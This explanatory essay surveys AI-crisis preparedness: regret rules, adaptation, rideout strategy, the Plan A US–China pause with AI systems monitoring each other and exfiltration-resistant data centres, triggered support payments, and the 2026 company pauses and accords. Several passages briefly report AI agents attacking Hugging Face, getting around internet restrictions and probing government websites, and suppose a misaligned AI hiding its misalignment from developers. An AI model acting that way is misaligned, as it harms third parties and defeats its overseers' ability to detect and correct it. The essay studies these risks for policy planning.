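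The regret rule is also flawed because it ignores probabilities. A scenario with one chance in a thousand can decide the choice if somebody includes it in the table. Each of the three policies has some regret in at least one scenario. No-regret actions are usually smaller measures that can be combined with any policy, such as backup records for hospitals, which might add 2 to every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

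In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, an interview from September 2025, Ball, who was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that superintelligence may arrive soon but thinks it is too early to regulate it. He prefers measures of this kind, which people are unlikely to regret, to a bet on one vision of the future. He notes that many protections against catastrophe also make today's products more reliable. That is a good argument for protections that do both, but a weaker one for an inspection system or a way to halt training worldwide, which would take years to build and be useful mainly if things go badly.

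### Why start before the crisis?

Presidents seldom get to choose which crises they deal with. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks, and that Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab uprisings drew him back in. They want the government to plan for an AI crisis now because it may not be able to choose when to start paying attention to one.

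Chatham House (2026), a policy institute in London, blames the failure of international AI governance on economic and political incentives that make coordination nearly impossible, not on a lack of foresight. A crisis might change those incentives, but governments in a crisis mostly speed up arrangements that already exist. Chatham House therefore recommends preparing draft treaties, diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts in advance. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* gives individuals similar advice, comparing the moment when AI policy suddenly becomes urgent to the last weeks before the Covid-19 shutdowns.

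*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American AGI project make contingency plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, America's general plan for nuclear war from 1961. It lists events that need a plan, including the theft of model weights, strong evidence that China is about to reach AGI, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. If the project paused because of an imminent catastrophe, the US would tell China, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and begin work on a non-proliferation treaty. The planners would need to decide beforehand what evidence could convince China without revealing how to build the same capability.

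The nuclear plan also shows the risk of planning in too much detail. Its first version gave the president no practical way to leave China out of an attack on the Soviet Union, even if China had stayed out of the war. An AI plan that specified only one response to one suspect could fail in the same way.

A more optimistic reason to wait is that better AI could solve many problems more easily than people can now. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give several reasons why some problems cannot wait. Some will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For others, the chance to act will pass early, an early decision will set a precedent, or the solution will take years to put in place. People may also find it easier to agree on fair terms while nobody knows who will benefit most.

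A rule against claiming resources in space is easier to agree on before any country is able to claim them. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that claimed resources in space first could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. A temporary advantage can have lasting effects. Russia used a temporary military advantage to expand its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still benefits from that land.

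AI agents, which act on their owners' behalf, raise the same issue sooner. Early decisions about protocols and liability still shape the internet. For agents, nobody has settled who pays when one does damage, or whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed into its territory. It seems more reasonable to wait on the science of machine consciousness, since future AI might make progress where people have not. Governments would still need interim rules, because companies will keep building possibly conscious systems in the meantime.

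### Preparing without a deal

Plenty of early work needs no agreement with a rival. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of measures. The first changes AI systems or limits who gets them, while the second, adaptation, assumes AI will spread and reduces the harm. They expect the first kind to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated \$4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

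They divide adaptation by where it interrupts the harm. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes them less likely to try, for instance through agreements between countries to track and prosecute them. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps with AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in the grid's software. Remedy limits the damage of a successful attack, such as with backup power for hospitals. If these cut attempts by 30 per cent, the success rate by half and the damage per success by 40 per cent, the expected damage falls to

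$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.21$$

of what it was. Three mediocre measures can therefore do as much as one very good one, provided that attackers who get past the first are not also the ones best able to get past the others.

A society also has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying risks, finding possible responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". Adaptation can be slow. Countries took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and society may not have that long to adapt to AI. Adapting afterwards is also impossible if nobody survives the harm, so adaptation cannot replace efforts to prevent the worst cases.

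Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also centers on resilience. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare AI development to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where the government has only limited control over the speed and must keep the boat upright. They took the word "rideout" from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it. By the late 1960s, both had weapons that would survive a first strike, so a leader who received an alarming report could wait for a better one. Frelinger and Mueller want the same patience in the AI competition, so that one mistake or misunderstanding does not start a war.

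The comparison supports building things that can survive an attack, but the superpowers took more than a decade to do so. The comparison also works less well if the danger is AI that nobody controls, because a second-strike force deters governments but may not deter such an AI.

Jackson adds an economic reason for resilience. He separates the sprint to advanced AI from the marathon of using it, in which accidents and disruption eat into the benefits. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI but loses 60 to such incidents. Another starts two years later and loses only 30. The second overtakes the first in total after about four years and eight months, since

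$$40t = 70(t-2) \quad \text{when} \quad t \approx 4.7.$$

This assumes that benefits and accidents build up gradually. If the first country's lead lets it dominate the second during those two years, the long-term competition never takes place.

### Writing a plan out to the end

The proposal to "pause AI until it is safe" leaves open which training runs would stop, whether companies would move their researchers to places like Dubai, who would decide that AI is safe enough to resume, and what China would do in the meantime. The AI Futures Project tests proposals by writing a detailed story of how they would play out, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. A proposal needs more work if it succeeds in the story only because a rival acts stupidly.

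The group's main example is Plan A, which it published in July 2026. According to *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the plan, America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them. This is a sensible rule for testing advice to an American president, who can choose his own actions but not China's. However, it means the story doesn't test whether the American government would make those good decisions.

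The method has the usual weakness that the people who write a plan also write the rival's response. They could instead have someone who thinks the plan will fail write the response, or have people play the rival in a tabletop exercise and compare the result with the story.

### How Plan A would work

In the story, the US proposes joint AI regulation to China in the late 2020s. The two countries first take control of the supply of new chips. Only a few firms, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed customer. The two countries then trace and inspect the existing chips.

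Companies keep training and selling AI, while both countries jointly raise a limit on how capable it can be. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the limit, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of copies then work on alignment inside data centres with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Around 2040, if everyone is confident that the systems are aligned, the systems receive final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making policy. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

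The planners think China might accept because it shares America's fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This is plausible and fits what the games of a US-led pause suggested about bargaining power, but it also means America would be harder to persuade than China.

Going too slowly is also dangerous. The planners estimate that a secret project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A rough calculation suggests this could be optimistic. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as the Centre for Future Generations' figures suggest, then after about four years the hidden chips could do as much as all the world's chips could at the time of the deal. The planners' estimate therefore holds only if algorithms improve more slowly, or if a dangerous system takes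 far more computing power than the world had when the deal began.

If the deal collapsed, the new race would be even faster than the one the deal had stopped, because the world would by then have far more computing power. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two remedies. Each country could hold switches that destroy the other's new data centres, or the US could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

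This part of the plan seems the weakest, because progress is hard to reverse once people depend on it for food and rent. By 2036 or 2037 in the story, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend that rises with the amount of computing power. Destroying the new data centres would wipe out most of their income. The threat might hold the deal together for that reason, but a president facing hungry voters would have a strong incentive to disable the switch first.

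Others object to the plan's starting point. If Frelinger and Mueller are right that governments can do little about the speed of AI, the US and China will have no limit to raise together. If Chatham House is right about the deadlock, the two countries will not sign anything before a crisis. Kokotajlo has moved partway towards the critics and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American research, so slowing American research would also slow China. This approach removes the need for a treaty at the start, but his claim about Chinese progress becomes weaker each time a Chinese laboratory does something first.

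Smaller parts of the plan do not require a deal. Kokotajlo suggests chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and a rule that companies spend 80 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and only 20 per cent on research. He and his colleagues also hope that a finished plan will be ready when a crisis makes politicians look for one.

### Support that starts by itself

Plan A's citizens' dividend starts at \$25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches \$1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Those sums depend on growth that may never happen. After its economic games, RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends more modest emergency spending, which legislators could approve now and which would start only if specified conditions were met.

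The idea has precedents. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to Americans once the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. With a rule like this, people who can't pay their rent don't have to wait months for a legislature to agree on help.

Her trigger was designed for ordinary recessions and could miss job losses caused by AI. If 76 out of 100 adults work and 4 are looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5 per cent. If AI then replaces 4 of the workers and they give up looking for work, the official rate rises only to about 5.3 per cent (4 out of 76), which is too small a rise to trigger payments. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would detect the loss, but it would need an adjustment for ageing, since more people retiring also lowers that share.

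The payments also need funding. RAND recommends that countries coordinate their taxes on AI, because a company could otherwise move its profits to wherever taxes are lowest. A legislature can repeal a trigger like any other law, so the support is only as secure as voters' influence over legislators. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this influence will shrink, it makes sense to pass the law before anyone needs the support.

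### Did the promises of 2026 hold?

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to a TIME report cited in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, from the same month. The change removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when pausing would have hurt the company most. A company can rewrite a pledge like this, which makes it a contingency plan rather than a binding commitment.

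Yet Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

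OpenAI's own pauses followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

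These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop during a race, which many players in Intelligence Rising would not do. They are much weaker evidence that triggered commitments work. When news agencies cannot agree on which event caused a pause, it probably had no clear public trigger. OpenAI also said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company decides when its pause ends.

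On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. An auditor could still make the accord useful by publishing its findings, because a company loses more from breaking a promise when the public knows about it.

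Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that the US and China also agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted such a channel. It was probably easier to agree on than a pause because neither country has to give anything up. The two governments use different names for the talks, which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". We don't yet know whether either government would use the channel after an embarrassing accident of its own.

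In all four cases, people accepted restraint most readily when it was temporary, when they controlled it, or when it required no sacrifice. None of the cases yet shows a company or government acting against its own interests to keep a promise because it had made that promise earlier.

### What resists planning

Dates are hard to plan around. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives no definitive timeline for AGI because such precision would mislead. It notes that a long period of stagnation would change the whole strategic picture. A plan tied to an event, such as the first AI that can run its own research, holds up better when forecasts are wrong than a plan tied to a year such as 2028.

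But a plan that depends on an event works only if someone notices the event. Kokotajlo worries about hidden failures, in which a misaligned AI understands that it is misaligned and conceals this until it no longer needs to. A law that halts training "if an AI attempts to deceive its developers" would never take effect against an AI that deceived them successfully. Planners can instead choose triggers they can observe, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, but those are only loosely related to the danger.

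Nobody can plan a detailed response to a capability that nobody has imagined. Planners in 1990 could have prepared for an attack on the telephone network, but hardly for a rumour that spread through social media in an afternoon. They could still have trained people to improvise together and kept some money and staff free. An exercise gives people practice in improvising even when its scenario turns out to be wrong, which is one reason to value it.

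Future governments also have to consent. The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The US left the nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect. A deal like Plan A's, signed in 2029, would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036 and whatever happens to China's leadership. If there were three changes of leader in the two countries, and each new one had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the deal, it would last through all three with a probability of

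$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51.$$

Advanced AI might offer a way round this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could let countries make commitments that they cannot revoke, even if all of them come to regret it. Such a treaty would remain in force whoever won later elections, but it would also bind people who had no vote on it to decisions made by leaders who had never seen the technology they were regulating. This is a strong reason to give early agreements an end date.
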